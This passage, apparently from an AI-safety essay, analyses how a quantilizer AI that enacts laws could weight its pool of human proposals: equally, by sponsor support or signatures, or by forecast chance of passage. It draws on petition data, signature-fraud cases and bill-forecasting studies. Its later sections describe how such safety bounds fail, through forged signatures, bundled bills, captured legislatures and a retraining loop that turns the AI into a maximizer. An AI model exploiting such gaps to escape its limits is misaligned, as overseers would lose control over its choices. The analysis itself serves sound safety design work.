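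Opponents of the increase argued that it would shut out ordinary citizens. Consumer Watchdog found that only five of the 26 states with initiatives charged a fee, and the highest outside California was Mississippi's $500. At the new rate, a group that filed three versions of a measure would pay $6,000. According to a California Legislature analysis (2015), Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger had vetoed a similar bill in 2010, saying it would make the process harder for citizen groups. Low replied that a true grassroots campaign would find the money. The state set the $200 fee in 1943, when it was worth $2,500 to $3,000 in 2015 dollars, so even the new fee is lower in real terms.

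For a quantilizer, a flat fee deters the wrong people. It excludes people with unusual ideas and little money, whose proposals are the main reason for weighting every proposal equally, but hardly affects a wealthy sponsor. Filling the top 1% of a 10,000-proposal pool would cost $202,000 at the new rate, and California campaigns routinely spend millions on gathering signatures alone.

A fee that rises with each filing would discourage floods more fairly. If a person's first proposal cost $200, the second $400, the third $600 and so on, 101 filings would cost about $1.03 million, while someone with a single idea would pay no more than under the old rules. But 101 people filing one copy each would pay only $20,200 in total, so the rule would also have to include a way to detect coordinated groups.

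Banning a category of proposals is another option, but people may find ways around the ban. In 1995, the House of Representatives prohibited bills that commemorate particular dates. Straus and Nagel found that the number of such measures fell over the next few Congresses, then returned to its earlier level or higher.

McLaughlin filed a single measure in his own name and paid the fee, so merging duplicates and limiting each person to one proposal would have left it in the pool. A lawyer determined enough to file it might well have paid a $2,000 fee.

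## Weighting by sponsor support

McLaughlin filed his measure alone, so a rule that counts backers would have given it almost no weight. Under such a rule, a proposal's base probability is its own number of supporters divided by the total for the pool:

b(a) = s(a) / Σ s,

where s(a) is the number of legislators, signatories or organizations behind proposal a, including its author.

Weighting proposals by support greatly reduces the maximum chance that a quantilizer enacts one that only its sponsor supports. Yasseri, Hale and Margetts (2013), in *Modeling the rise in Internet-based petitions*, tracked every public petition on the UK government's website from August 2011 to February 2013. The 19,789 petitions gathered 7,303,019 signatures, an average of 369 each, but half had only one. A 1% quantilizer would have at most a 1 in 198 chance of enacting a particular one-signature petition if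 all petitions had equal weight, and at most a 1 in 73,000 chance if they were weighted by signatures.

The rule also limits these petitions as a group. Together they have 0.14% of the signatures, so even if the AI ranked them above all others, a 1% quantilizer would enact one of them at most 14% of the time, compared with every time under equal weights.

### What a cosponsor's name is worth

This weighting makes the AI safer only if harmful proposals that score well attract less support than other high-scoring proposals. That seems plausible for legislators, who sign bills under their own names and may have to defend them at the next election. A legislator with an extreme bill should therefore struggle to find cosponsors.

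Research on cosponsorship partly supports this. *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking* (Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman, 2022) describes a cosponsor's signature as a public endorsement that is probably sincere, because members of Congress rarely vote against a bill they have cosponsored. *Dynamics of Cosponsorship* (Kessler and Krehbiel, 1996) found that when House members signed bills in the 103rd Congress, their timing was more consistent with trying to inform colleagues than with trying to please voters. A signature meant for colleagues is more likely to reflect the bill's contents than one meant for voters, who may hear only its title.

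But cosponsoring a bill takes little effort. The average House member cosponsored 185 House bills in 1997–99 and 270 in 2007–09, according to Chicago Booth, and few members can have studied 270 bills closely. In 1967, Senator Everett Dirksen admitted that a colleague with a good sales pitch could get his name on a 50-page bill he knew nothing about. Members also sign some bills to return favours. Harbridge-Yong and colleagues found that members who cosponsor more of the other party's bills attract a larger share of their own cosponsors from that party.

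*Signalling Incentives and the Quality of Legislation* (Giommoni, Morelli and Paserman, 2022) examines what happened after the US House dropped its limit of 25 signatories per bill in 1979. The Senate had no limit, so the study compares the two chambers before and after the change, using 117,456 bills and 5,670 laws from 1973 to 1989. Once House members could freely sign one another's bills, they introduced far fewer of their own. Later laws also cited the House's laws more often, and more of the House's laws entered the US Code, the official compilation of permanent federal law.

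For a quantilizer, the fall in the number of bills is the more useful result. Weighting proposals by their number of supporters instead of equally rewards people for joining an existing proposal rather than filing copies of it. The improvement in quality is weaker evidence, because a harmful law can be cited often and because Giommoni and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to Congress having more time to revise each bill, a stage that a quantilizer skips. None of these studies measures whether bills with many cosponsors do less harm.

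### How a few proposals come to hold most of the weight

Only 0.7% of the UK petitions reached 10,000 signatures, and 0.1% reached 100,000. If these percentages are accurate, about 140 petitions received more than two fifths of all the signatures, and about 20 of them received more than a quarter.

A standard measure of such concentration is the *effective number* of proposals:

effective number = 1 / Σ b(a)².

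The effective number of proposals is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. That sum is the probability that two independent draws from the base distribution produce the same proposal. With 10,000 equally weighted proposals, the effective number is 10,000. If 20 of them hold 2% of the weight each and the rest share the remaining 60% equally, it falls to about 124. The pool on the UK site contained almost 20,000 petitions, but the site's figures imply an effective number of at most about 250.

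Such concentration can leave a quantilizer with only one proposal to choose from. Suppose a proposal has 1% of all signatures and the AI ranks it first. It fills the top 1% by itself, so a 1% quantilizer is certain to enact it. The safety bound still holds, but the AI picks the same proposal a maximizer would. In the UK pool, 1% was about 73,000 signatures, so any of the 20 or so largest petitions could have been chosen this way.

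A larger q lowers a petition's maximum chance of being chosen, though not always enough. A petition with 100,000 signatures would have at most a 14% chance under a 10% quantilizer. But *What, When and Where of petitions submitted to the UK Government* (2019) lists a September 2015 petition to stop all immigration and close the borders, with 463,501 signatures. Added to the earlier pool, it would have had about 6% of the weight, and so up to a 60% chance.

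The same study suggests that the concentration was not limited to one period. It covers the 10,950 petitions accepted during the 2015–2017 parliament, of which 486 reached 10,000 signatures and 65 reached 100,000. Up to 10,000 signatures, the counts follow a power law with an exponent of 1.42, so about 38% of the petitions that reach a given number of signatures go on to reach ten times as many. The largest petitions therefore hold most of the total. The drop is steeper above 10,000 signatures, with only 13% of the petitions that reached that level going on to reach 100,000.

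Cosponsorship is much less concentrated, because a legislature has few members and each can sign a bill only once. At 270 bills per member, the 435 voting members of the House add about 117,000 signatures in total. Even a bill that all of them signed would have less than 0.4% of those signatures, and a 1% quantilizer would choose it at most 37% of the time.

Public signatures also depend heavily on early publicity. Hale, Margetts and Yasseri (2013), in *Petition Growth and Success Rates on the UK No. 10 Downing Street*, followed 8,326 petitions on the government's previous website. Only 534 reached the 500 signatures needed for an official response, 230 of them on the day they opened. On the later site, Yasseri and colleagues found that petitions lost nearly all their ability to attract new signers within ten hours, and that about half of the site's users arrived through Facebook or Twitter.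 A proposal's weight would therefore depend largely on who shared it on the first day, which has no obvious connection to how much harm it would do.

### Minorities that care intensely

Signatures on a petition show how many people support a proposal, but not how many oppose it. Suppose that in a country of 50 million adults, 2% want to ban childhood vaccination and 90% oppose a ban. The supporters care so much that all one million sign. Most people favour another proposal, to make prescriptions easier to renew, and hardly anyone objects to it, but only 50,000 sign. If proposals are weighted by signatures, the vaccination ban gets 20 times as much weight as the prescription proposal.

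The ban's opponents can do little about this. If the pool has 50 million signatures, the ban holds 2% of the weight. If five million opponents signed a counter-petition, the total would rise to 55 million and the ban's share would fall only to 1.8%. A 1% quantilizer that ranked the ban first would still be certain to enact it.

Fewer than 1% of the UK's population signed the actual immigration petition. The signature count doesn't show how many of the rest would have signed a petition against it.

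Intense support can still be useful information. People with a rare disease know better than most what a proposal to fund its treatment is worth, and a rule that ignored intensity would neglect them. But the same count can't distinguish a proposal that helps a few people and does little harm to others from one that a few people want even though it would harm everyone else. Surveys can show the difference because they also record opponents' views.

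### Bought and forged signatures

In the summer of 2026, election officials in Lincoln, Nebraska, rejected more than 65% of over 30,000 signatures on three petitions about term limits and voting rules for city elections, according to KIOS's *Local News for Monday, 8/10/26* (2026). Stanton (2026) reported in *More Than 13,000 Lincoln Petition Signatures Deemed Fraudulent* that some of the signers were not registered to vote, but that officials suspected fraud in more than 13,300 cases, or 67.6% of the rejections. If a quantilizer had used the unchecked totals, suspected fraudulent signatures would have supplied over two fifths of these petitions' weight.

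The motive for the forgery may have been money. Investigators found no connection between the first five suspects and any political group. Nebraska's governor blames paying collectors for each signature and wants them paid by the hour instead, according to *Nebraska Officials Defend Election Integrity Following Petition Signature Fraud* (Stanton, 2026). Forged signatures can therefore add weight to a proposal even if its sponsors don't know about the forgery.

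Bluewin's *Fedpol conducts searches in connection with suspected electoral fraud* reports about 30,000 suspected forged signatures for around twenty Swiss initiatives, and police searches of organizations paid to collect signatures. Colorado Politics' *Grand jury indicts 2 petition circulators in 2024 signature-forgery case* (2026) reports that a Colorado grand jury indicted two paid collectors on charges of forging signatures for a 2024 measure on school choice. The measure had enough valid signatures without the allegedly forged ones, and voters rejected it.

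These systems can tolerate some fraud because a forged signature matters only if it carries a petition over a threshold, and voters still decide whether the proposal passes. The Swiss government said it had no reliable evidence that forgery alone had brought about any vote, according to Swissinfo. But if a proposal's weight is proportional to its signatures, every undetected forgery raises its chance of becoming law.

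The price need not be high. *State investigating apparent voter petition fraud tied to SLO County* (Velie, 2026) describes a March 2026 video from California in which a signature collector tells a homeless man to sign another voter's name for $5. At that price, a sponsor could buy enough forged signatures to hold 1% of a pool as large as the UK's for about $370,000. A 1% quantilizer would then be certain to enact the sponsor's proposal if the AI ranked it first. If officials caught two thirds of the forgeries, the cost would triple, but a wealthy sponsor could still afford it.

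Nebraska checks every signature against the voter's record, but the UK site that Yasseri and colleagues studied asked only for a valid email address and a postcode. Software could supply both for far less than $5.

The known cases of forgery may also be the careless ones. In Massachusetts, a commission found that 657 signatures on one candidate's nomination papers appeared in the same order on another candidate's, according to IBTimes UK's *Republican Election Integrity Campaigner Ann Manning Martin Disqualified From Primary Ballot*. Shuffling the names would have made the forgery harder to detect.

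Cosponsors are much harder to fake, since a legislature's members are few and well known. Organizations fall in between. If each organization counts once, a sponsor can register new ones, and if each is weighted by its membership, its leaders can commit thousands of people who never read the proposal.

### A minimum number of supporters

The designers could use signatures only to admit proposals to the pool, and then weight the admitted ones equally. A vaccination ban with a million signatures would then have the same weight as a proposal that just qualified. The White House's former petition site used a similar threshold, listing only petitions that gained 150 signatures within 30 days, according to *The Message or the Messenger?* (2017).

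The next table applies several thresholds to the UK petitions. It shows the chance that a quantilizer enacts one particular harmful proposal if that proposal qualifies and the AI ranks it first.

| Signatures required | Petitions left | 1% quantilizer | 10% quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,789 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 500 | about 990 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | about 790 | 13% | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | about 140 | 72% | 7.2% |
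| 100,000 | about 20 | 100% | 50% |

A high signature threshold keeps out more fringe proposals but leaves so few others that the AI's choice is hardly random. A threshold of 500 already removes 95% of the petitions.

Thresholds also bring back the problem of copies. With 500 signatures required, ten copies of a harmful proposal would fill the top 1%. The 5,000 signatures would cost $25,000 at the California price, compared with $370,000 when weight is proportional to signatures. The designers would have to merge duplicates or stop people from signing more than one version.

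Madrid's experience suggests that thresholds can also exclude good proposals. Residents can propose local laws on the city's online platform, and a proposal goes to a vote if 1% of the population supports it. According to OECD's *Decide Madrid*, residents vote for or against the proposal, and the city council then spends 30 days reviewing it if it wins. The city has about 2.7 million residents over 16, and more than 400,000 of them have registered on the platform, according to the European Commission. A proposal therefore needs about 27,000 supporters, or one in fifteen registered users.

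The GovLab concluded that this hurdle and a wait of over a year had impeded participation. It also found many duplicate proposals, which make the threshold harder to reach because an idea with 50,000 supporters fails if they divide evenly among three versions. According to Democracy Technologies, many residents felt that the council ignored proposals that had reached the threshold.

Any threshold will also change how people sign. Hale and colleagues found that support on the earlier UK site grew more slowly once a petition had passed 500 signatures. On the later site, petitions rarely grew much beyond 100,000. People seem to stop campaigning when more signatures would bring no reward. If every signature added weight, large campaigns would have a reason to continue, and the weights might become more concentrated than the existing counts suggest.

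### A cap on each proposal's weight

Another option is to keep weights proportional to support but cap each proposal's share of the total at a fixed value m. No proposal's chance of enactment can then exceed m/q. With a cap of 0.1%, a 1% quantilizer would enact any given proposal at most 10% of the time.

The cap also guarantees a minimum effective number. If no b(a) exceeds m, then

Σ b(a)² ≤ m × Σ b(a) = m,

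so the effective number is at least 1/m. A cap of 0.1% guarantees at least 1,000, compared with at most about 250 for the uncapped UK petitions.

In that pool, the cap would apply to any petition with more than about 7,300 signatures. Extra signatures, forged or real, would add no weight, so the immigration petition would have the same weight as one with 10,000 signatures. But a sponsor could still split a campaign into ten similar proposals and bring each up to the cap, so the designers would again need to merge duplicates.

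The designers would also have to decide where the excess weight goes. The 140 or so largest UK petitions would fall from over 40% of the weight to 14%. If the other petitions shared the difference in proportion to their signatures, their weights, including those of fringe proposals, would rise by half or more. The designers could instead assign the excess to leaving the law unchanged, which has no cost. No proposal would then gain weight, but the AI would have to go further down its ranking to fill the same q.

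### Support from several parties or regions

The designers could also count only support that crosses a political divide. For example, in a two-party legislature, a bill's weight could be its number of cosponsors from whichever party supplied fewer. A bill with 200 cosponsors from one party and 3 from the other would have a weight of 3, while a bill with 40 from each would have a weight of 40.

Harbridge-Yong and colleagues offer some reason to think this would reduce harm. They argue that sponsors who seek help from the other party often remove the parts of a bill that party finds most objectionable. Using all public bills introduced in Congress from 1973 to 2016, they found that members of both the majority and the minority were much more successful at advancing their bills if they drew a larger share of their cosponsors from the other party. Success in Congress is more useful for predicting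 which bills will pass, though, and is not evidence of low harm.

A two-party rule protects each party's supporters from proposals that only the other side wants. It gives less protection to people whom neither party represents, such as children or foreigners, and none against harm that both parties overlook. Members could also trade signatures across party lines, and would have more reason to if signatures determined which bills became law. The rule would have given almost no weight to the early campaign against the slave trade, because few politicians of any party supported it.

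A regional rule could similarly set a proposal's weight by its support in the region where it is least popular. This would make it harder to harm one region for the benefit of the others. It would also limit the effect of local fraud. Swissinfo's *Thousands of fake signatures flagged in Swiss people's initiative* reports that 3,308 of the 3,626 invalid signatures in one initiative came from the canton of Geneva. Under a regional rule, extra signatures from Geneva would not raise a proposal's weight unless support there was the lowest in the country.

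But neither rule counts opponents. If the 2% who want to ban vaccination are spread evenly across the country, they can meet a requirement for 1% support in every region, and a few sympathetic legislators in each party may be enough to give their bill some weight.

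## Weighting by likelihood of passage

A few sympathetic legislators can cosponsor a ban on childhood vaccination, but it becomes law only if a majority votes for it. The third weighting uses this difference. Write p(a) for the chance that proposal a would become law through the ordinary process, with no AI making the choice. Its base probability is that chance divided by the sum of the chances for the whole pool:

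b(a) = p(a) / Σ p.

### An average that people can measure

If the forecasts are right, Σ p is the number of laws the legislature would be expected to pass, and Σ p(a) c(a) is their expected total hidden cost. So

base cost = expected hidden cost of all the laws passed / expected number of laws passed.

When proposals are weighted by likelihood of passage, the base cost is the average hidden cost of an enacted law. It is the only one of the four base costs with a track record. Under other weightings, a researcher has to count each enacted law in inverse proportion to its chance of passing. Here the base probability is proportional to that chance, so the two cancel and every enacted law counts once. A researcher can draw a random sample of laws from thirty years ago and estimate the average harm they did, counting the beneficial ones as zero.

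The guarantee also becomes easier to interpret, because it compares the quantilizer's laws with Congress's, and citizens know what living under Congress's laws is like. A 10% quantilizer's expected hidden harm per law is at most ten times that of an ordinary law. If it made as many laws as Congress, its total expected hidden harm could be up to ten times that of Congress, which is not reassuring.

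Weighting by likelihood of passage also limits how much probability a single proposal can have. A proposal's chance of passage is at most 1, so its base probability is at most 1/Σ p, where Σ p is the expected number of laws. The 118th Congress enacted 274 laws, which implies a limit of about 0.36%. A 1% quantilizer would choose any given proposal at most 36% of the time, and a 10% quantilizer at most 3.6%. By contrast, a single petition can hold several percent of all signatures.

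The average somewhat understates the hidden cost of non-ceremonial laws because nearly a third of the laws in the Pew count were ceremonial. If the ceremonial laws do no harm, leaving them out raises the average by about half. Designers who want a meaningful base cost should exclude them.

### How well forecasters do

The designers can observe only what the legislature did in the past, so they need a model that estimates a bill's chance of passage from its features. Yano, Smith and Wilkerson (2012), in *Textual Predictors of Bill Survival in Congressional Committees*, tried to predict which bills would get out of committee, using each bill's sponsor, committee and contents. The Monkey Cage's *Congress's Magic Words* (2012) notes that once a forecaster knew the words in a bill, knowing the sponsor helped surprisingly little. Words associated with spending, such as "authorize", improved a bill's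 chances.

Nay (2016), in *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model*, predicted enactment itself. He trained models on earlier Congresses and tested them on the next one, seven times, covering 68,863 bills from 2001 to 2015. About 4% became law. The table shows how often each model ranked a randomly chosen enacted bill above a randomly chosen failed one, where guessing would score 0.5.

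| Information used | At introduction | With the latest version of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Sponsor, committee and other context | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.96 |

A quantilizer that draws from bills as their sponsors filed them can use only the first column. The second column is better partly because it reflects progress that bills have already made. About 87% of the bills never got a second version, so a revised text is a sign that Congress is working on a bill. Nay's system later supplied the "prognosis" that millions of people could see beside each bill on GovTrack, according to Vanderbilt University (2017). It gave that year's Republican health care bill a 15% chance, and the effort failed in the Senate.

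In *How Predictable is Your State?*, Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle (2018) used a million state bills to predict which would reach a vote of the full chamber. Their models were right 86% of the time at introduction, compared with 68% for always guessing the more common outcome. Including later events such as amendments raised their accuracy to 94%. Fewer than 15% of bills reached such a vote in New Jersey and Massachusetts, but about 75% did in Colorado and Arkansas. Across all states, over 30% of bills became law.

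These rates determine how far the weighting can raise a proposal above an equal share. A proposal certain to pass has a relative weight of one divided by the average chance of passage. In Congress, where 1.7% of bills and joint resolutions became law, that is about 59 times an equal share. In a state that enacts 30%, it is only 3.3 times, so the result would be much closer to equal weighting.

Some newer systems predict only how a bill will fare if it comes to a vote. Mizrahi, Berkovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Framework of Voting Prediction of Parliament Members*, predicted how individual members would vote in Canada, Israel, Tunisia, the United Kingdom and the United States, then added up the predictions. They got 82% to 84% of bill outcomes right. But their method learns from recorded votes, and most proposals in the pool never reach a recorded vote.

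Language models pose a different problem because their training data may include a past bill's outcome. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using such models in economics, describes asking OpenAI's GPT-4o whether each of 10,000 randomly chosen congressional bills was likely to pass the House or the Senate, once plainly and once with an instruction to ignore anything that happened after the bill was introduced. Nobody can be sure that such an instruction works. The prompts also called for yes-or-no answers, which are of little use for weighting because every "no" would become a weight of zero.

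In *GPS-Bench*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this leak by relying mainly on a model whose training data ended in September 2021. They scored forecasts by averaging the share of adopted policies predicted correctly with the share of failed policies predicted correctly. Forecasts based on the proposal alone scored 0.80, and adding earlier political events raised the score to 0.89. Forecasts based only on the proposal's jurisdiction scored 0.86. Among proposals recent enough to rule out a leak, they found only three that had definitely failed, because a bill usually counts as failed only when its legislature adjourns. They have set aside 68 forecasts to check after the 119th Congress ends in January 2027.

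### The bottom of the scale

None of these scores shows whether a model can tell a 1% chance of passage from a 0.1% chance, which can matter more to a quantilizer than how well the model ranks the likeliest proposals. Suppose a pool contains 300 proposals that each have a 60% chance of passing and 9,700 that have almost no chance. The 300 likely proposals contribute 300 × 0.6 = 180 to the total weight. If the model gives each of the others a 1% chance, together they contribute 97, or 35% of the total. If it gives each of them 0.1%, they contribute 9.7, or 5%.

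| Forecast for each hopeless proposal | Their share of the weight | Worst-case chance that a 10% quantilizer enacts one of them | Worst-case chance that a 1% quantilizer enacts a particular one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35% | 100% | 0.36% |
| 0.5% | 21% | 100% | 0.22% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 51% | 0.05% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.005% |

If most of the harmful proposals have almost no chance of passing, overestimating that chance by a single percentage point undoes much of the protection, because there are thousands of such proposals and their small probabilities add up.

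Such an error barely changes the results of the usual tests. Nay points out that a model that always predicts failure is right about 96% of the time on his data. He preferred measures such as the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. When a bill fails, a forecast of 1% adds 0.0001 to the sum being averaged, and a forecast of 0.1% adds 0.000001. Nay's best model averaged 0.029 at introduction. Overstating every hopeless bill's chances tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, would therefore worsen the score by about a third of one percent.

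His forecasts with the latest texts ran from 0.01 to 0.99, and the median for failed bills was 0.01, so they give little information about probabilities below 0.01. Commercial forecasts can be coarser. LexisNexis, a legal data company, puts every bill with less than a 40% chance into a single "Low" band.

535.fyi's *Track record* (2026), from an anonymous site that forecasts Congress, claims much finer accuracy. The site multiplies a bill's chance of reaching a floor vote by its chance of passing that vote and its chance of surviving the other chamber and the president. By the site's own account, its forecasts of enactment were off by at most 0.4 percentage points on average in tests on five past Congresses. None of its live forecasts had resolved when it began publishing in June 2026. Even this accuracy would not be enough if the errors all fell on the proposals least likely to pass. A model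 that gave every hopeless proposal a 0.5% chance instead of 0.1% would be off by only 0.4 points, but would raise those proposals' share of the weight from 5% to 21%.

Betting prices are no substitute, because they would lead designers to give long shots too much weight. Kalshi, a US prediction market, sells contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so the price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied more than 300,000 of these contracts and found that low-priced ones pay out far less often than buyers need to break even. Whelan's summary of the study reports very large average losses on contracts priced below ten cents.

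The evidence on language models is mixed. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites an earlier test on 300 Kalshi questions in which leading models were overconfident and mostly did worse than the base rate. But in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), OpenAI's o3 was almost always right when it gave an event less than a 10% chance or more than a 90% chance. Of the 1,367 events in that test, 76% were about sports and 7% about politics. A model can also be right about events below 10% without being able to tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance.

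The designers can correct the total probability given to unlikely bills more easily than how it is divided among them. If 9,700 bills each have a 1% chance of passing, about 97 should pass, compared with about ten if each has a 0.1% chance. The results of one Congress are enough to tell which rate is closer, and the designers could scale the lowest forecasts down to match. But they could not check a small group of extreme proposals this way. A hundred such proposals would produce no laws 37% of the time if each had a 1% chance, and 90% of the time at 0.1%. The total could therefore be right while these proposals still had ten times their proper weight.

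A simpler remedy, which preserves the bound, is to give zero weight to any proposal with a forecast chance of passing below, say, 5%. In the example, only the 300 favourites would remain, and a 1% quantilizer would choose among the top three.

### What enacted laws have done

This weighting is appealing if enacted laws are tolerably safe, but the available measures of their safety are crude. By 2014, the US Supreme Court had held 176 acts of Congress unconstitutional in whole or in part, out of tens of thousands passed since 1789. That is well under 1%, but courts test whether a law is constitutional, not whether it does harm, and many laws never come before them.

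Repeal is no better as a measure, because legislatures also repeal laws that are merely obsolete and leave some harmful ones in force for generations. Congress did repeal most of the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act in 1989, a year after passing it, because many older people objected to paying for it. But the UK's Law Commission has prompted Parliament to repeal more than 3,000 whole acts since 1965, mostly because they no longer served any purpose.

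Cost-benefit reviews come closest to measuring cost, though they usually cover agency regulations rather than legislation. The economist Robert Hahn, in *Reviving Regulatory Reform* (2000), used US agencies' own figures and found that fewer than half of the regulations he examined had benefits that exceeded their costs. The legal scholar Richard Parker replied in *Grading the Government* (2003) that Hahn's method counted benefits as zero whenever agencies had not put a number on them. Even if Hahn was right, most of the regulations that failed his test would be moderate losses that societies can absorb.

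Some enacted laws were far worse. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilization law in 1907, and more than thirty US states eventually had one. Doctors sterilized about 60,000 people under these laws, many of them patients in state institutions. The Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law 8–1 in *Buck v. Bell* (1927). The farmers' party that governed Alberta passed a similar law in 1928, and the province sterilized some 2,800 people before repealing it in 1972. Sweden passed its law in 1934 under a Social Democratic government, and about 63,000 people were sterilized by 1975, although historians disagree about how many were coerced. A cross-party group of legislators sponsored Japan's 1948 law, which led to about 16,500 sterilizations without consent. Japan repealed the law in 1996, and its Supreme Court declared it unconstitutional in 2024.

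These bills had respectable sponsors and the support of many scientists, so a good forecaster would have given them a fair chance of passing. An AI that had learned from expert opinion of the 1920s might well have scored them highly. Neither the base distribution nor the score would then have screened them out, which is the case in which the full factor of 1/q applies.

Suppose one enacted law in 5,000 is this grave. A legislature that passes 274 laws then has about a 5% chance of passing at least one such law. For a 10% quantilizer choosing the same number of laws, the chance could be as high as 42%. Weighting by passage would protect people only from harm that legislators recognize and reject, so it cannot protect them from harm that a society endorses.

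### Whose preferences decide what passes

Weighting proposals by their likelihood of passage gives more weight to those favoured by people who influence the legislature. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, compared 1,779 policy questions from US surveys between 1981 and 2002 with what the government did. A change took effect about 18% of the time when a fifth of affluent Americans favoured it, and about 45% of the time when four fifths did. The views of the average citizen made almost no difference once the analysis controlled for the views of the affluent and of interest groups.

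Critics dispute how much this proves. The affluent and the middle class usually want the same things, so their influence is hard to separate. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulations to argue that the statistical method tends to understate the influence of average citizens. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), found that in the 185 cases where majorities of the two groups disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%.

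Taken at face value, the figures from Gilens and Page mean that strong support from the affluent makes a proposal about two and a half times as likely to pass. This effect is small compared with the 600-fold gap between a proposal with a 60% chance of passing and one with a 0.1% chance, but it could matter among the proposals the AI scores highly. If the score measures economic growth but not who bears the costs, proposals that shift costs onto people without savings may rank near the top. The weighting would not make those proposals less likely to be chosen, and might make them more likely.

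Electoral rules also skew the weights. According to The Fulcrum, the senators who voted for the main Republican budget bill of 2025 represented 44% of the country's population.

### Amended texts and bundled bills

A forecast of passage applies to a bill's number, but the text under that number can change completely. H.R. 3590 began in 2009 as a short bill on housing tax changes for members of the armed forces. The Senate replaced its text with what became the 906-page Affordable Care Act. H.R. 34 began as a bill of about 30 pages on tsunami warnings and became the 312-page 21st Century Cures Act.

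Nay's model gave the Affordable Care Act a 23% chance of passing based on the bill's first version, which was a housing bill, and 60% based on the latest. A quantilizer using the first forecast would assign the 23% to the housing bill. This would do no obvious harm here, but it shows that a bill's weight can reflect the chances of a law nobody has written yet. The average cost of enacted laws is calculated from final texts, after committees have found mistakes and opponents have won concessions. If the AI enacts bills as filed, it enacts different texts from the ones used to calculate that average.

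The designers could meet this objection by drawing the pool from a later stage, such as bills that a committee has reported or one chamber has passed. People wrote the amendments too, so these texts count as human proposals and the bound applies to them. The second column of Nay's table suggests that forecasts also improve at that stage. But the pool would be much smaller. House and Senate committees reported about 1,600 measures in the 118th Congress, so a 1% quantilizer would choose from the equivalent of about 16 equally likely measures.

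Bundling is harder to fix. The defence bill for 2025 ran to 1,259 pages and included bills on subjects as unrelated as police first-aid kits and reuniting Korean Americans with relatives in North Korea. A clause in such a bill has the same chance of passing as the whole bill. If someone slips a harmful clause with a 0.1% chance of passing alone into a bill with a 90% chance, the clause's weight rises 900-fold. The AI's score for the bill would mostly depend on its other contents.

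A model makes the reverse error when it counts bills absorbed into larger ones as failures, because it then treats their contents as unpopular even though Congress adopted them. Nay observes that tax bills are absorbed this way especially often.

The designers could split large bills into separate provisions, each with its own forecast. But legislators often accept one provision only because another comes with it. For example, one part of a bill might let companies close old power stations while another pays to retrain the workers. A quantilizer that drew only the first part would enact something no majority wanted. A safer rule would admit only bills that deal with a single subject, as most US state constitutions require. That would exclude the annual defence bill and much else that Congress must pass each year, so Congress would have to keep deciding those itself.

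### When the legislature itself is the danger

In March 1933, the German Reichstag voted 444 to 94 to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. The government had already jailed the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and stormtroopers stood in the hall. By the morning of the vote, a competent forecaster would have given the bill a high chance of passing.

In a captured legislature, the most harmful proposals are often the most likely to pass, so better forecasts make this weighting more dangerous. Suppose the 300 favourites in the earlier pool include one such bill, which has a 95% chance of passing, and the hopeless proposals each have a 0.1% chance. The bill then holds 0.5% of the total weight. If the AI ranks it first, a 1% quantilizer enacts it half the time, compared with 1% of the time under equal weighting.

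Quantilizing is still better here than maximizing or letting the captured legislature decide, since the legislature would pass the bill 95% of the time. A defender of the weighting could also say that no rule built on human institutions can survive their collapse. But designers could freeze the forecasting model while the legislature still works normally, so that a purge of the opposition does not immediately change the weights. They could also require a proposal to have a reasonable chance of passing in several independent legislatures, such as those of a country's states, though sterilization laws spread through many state legislatures.

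### After the AI takes over

All these forecasts describe a legislature that makes the final decision. Once the AI makes it instead, p(a) becomes the chance that a bill would have passed in a process that no longer exists. Nay warns that relationships learned from historical data can change unexpectedly, and handing the decision to an AI would be a larger change than any in his data. Legislators whose votes no longer decide anything would have less reason to read bills, bargain over them or reject those that merely sound good. They would also use their votes to take positions, as they already do with the insincere bills they add to the pool.

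Updating the model could make matters worse. Suppose that the designers retrain it after each session on the laws that took effect, which are now the AI's own choices. The first 10% quantilizer draws from the top 10% of the original distribution. The retrained model treats those as the proposals likely to become law, so the next session's quantilizer draws from the top 10% of the top 10%. If each session brings a similar pool and the score stays the same, then after k sessions the AI is drawing from the top qᵏ of the original distribution:

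| Session | Share of the original distribution that the AI draws from | Limit on over-representation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 |
| 2 | 1% | 100 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 10,000 |

The bound holds in every session relative to that session's weights, but the weights drift over time towards proposals that score highly, so the AI gradually becomes a maximizer even though q stays the same.

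Freezing the model when the AI takes over would prevent this, but its forecasts would become less accurate as parties and problems change. A better arrangement might be to leave a random tenth of all proposals to the legislature, which would debate, amend and vote on them as usual, with binding results. The designers would train the model on those proposals alone. Because the tenth is chosen at random, they could infer from it how the legislature would have treated the rest. This would also keep adding to the track record. However, the legislature's tenth would lack the AI's help, and the arrangement would work only if sponsors couldn't tell in advance which of their bills would go to the AI.

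Another option is to let the AI choose only among bills that both chambers have passed. Then nobody needs to forecast passage, and the pool consists of finished texts. But the AI could only reject some of the bills the legislature passed, and legislators might pass bills more carelessly if they expected the AI to discard most of them.

### The price in new ideas

The Chartists' first petition, which called for a secret ballot, would have fared badly under this weighting. Parliament refused to consider it, so a forecaster in 1839 would have put the chance of a secret ballot close to zero. If hopeless proposals are given a 0.1% chance of passage, each gets about a nineteenth of the share it would have under equal weighting. If the AI ranked the secret ballot first, a 1% quantilizer would then enact it 0.05% of the time, compared with 1% under equal weighting.

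Whole subjects can be given low weights in the same way. Le and colleagues checked 82,967 bills from the 114th to the 119th Congress and found 558 about AI, of which 14 had become law. A model trained on that record would give most AI bills a low weight, whatever their merits. Bills on new problems tend to pass rarely at first, because legislatures take years to agree on how to handle them.

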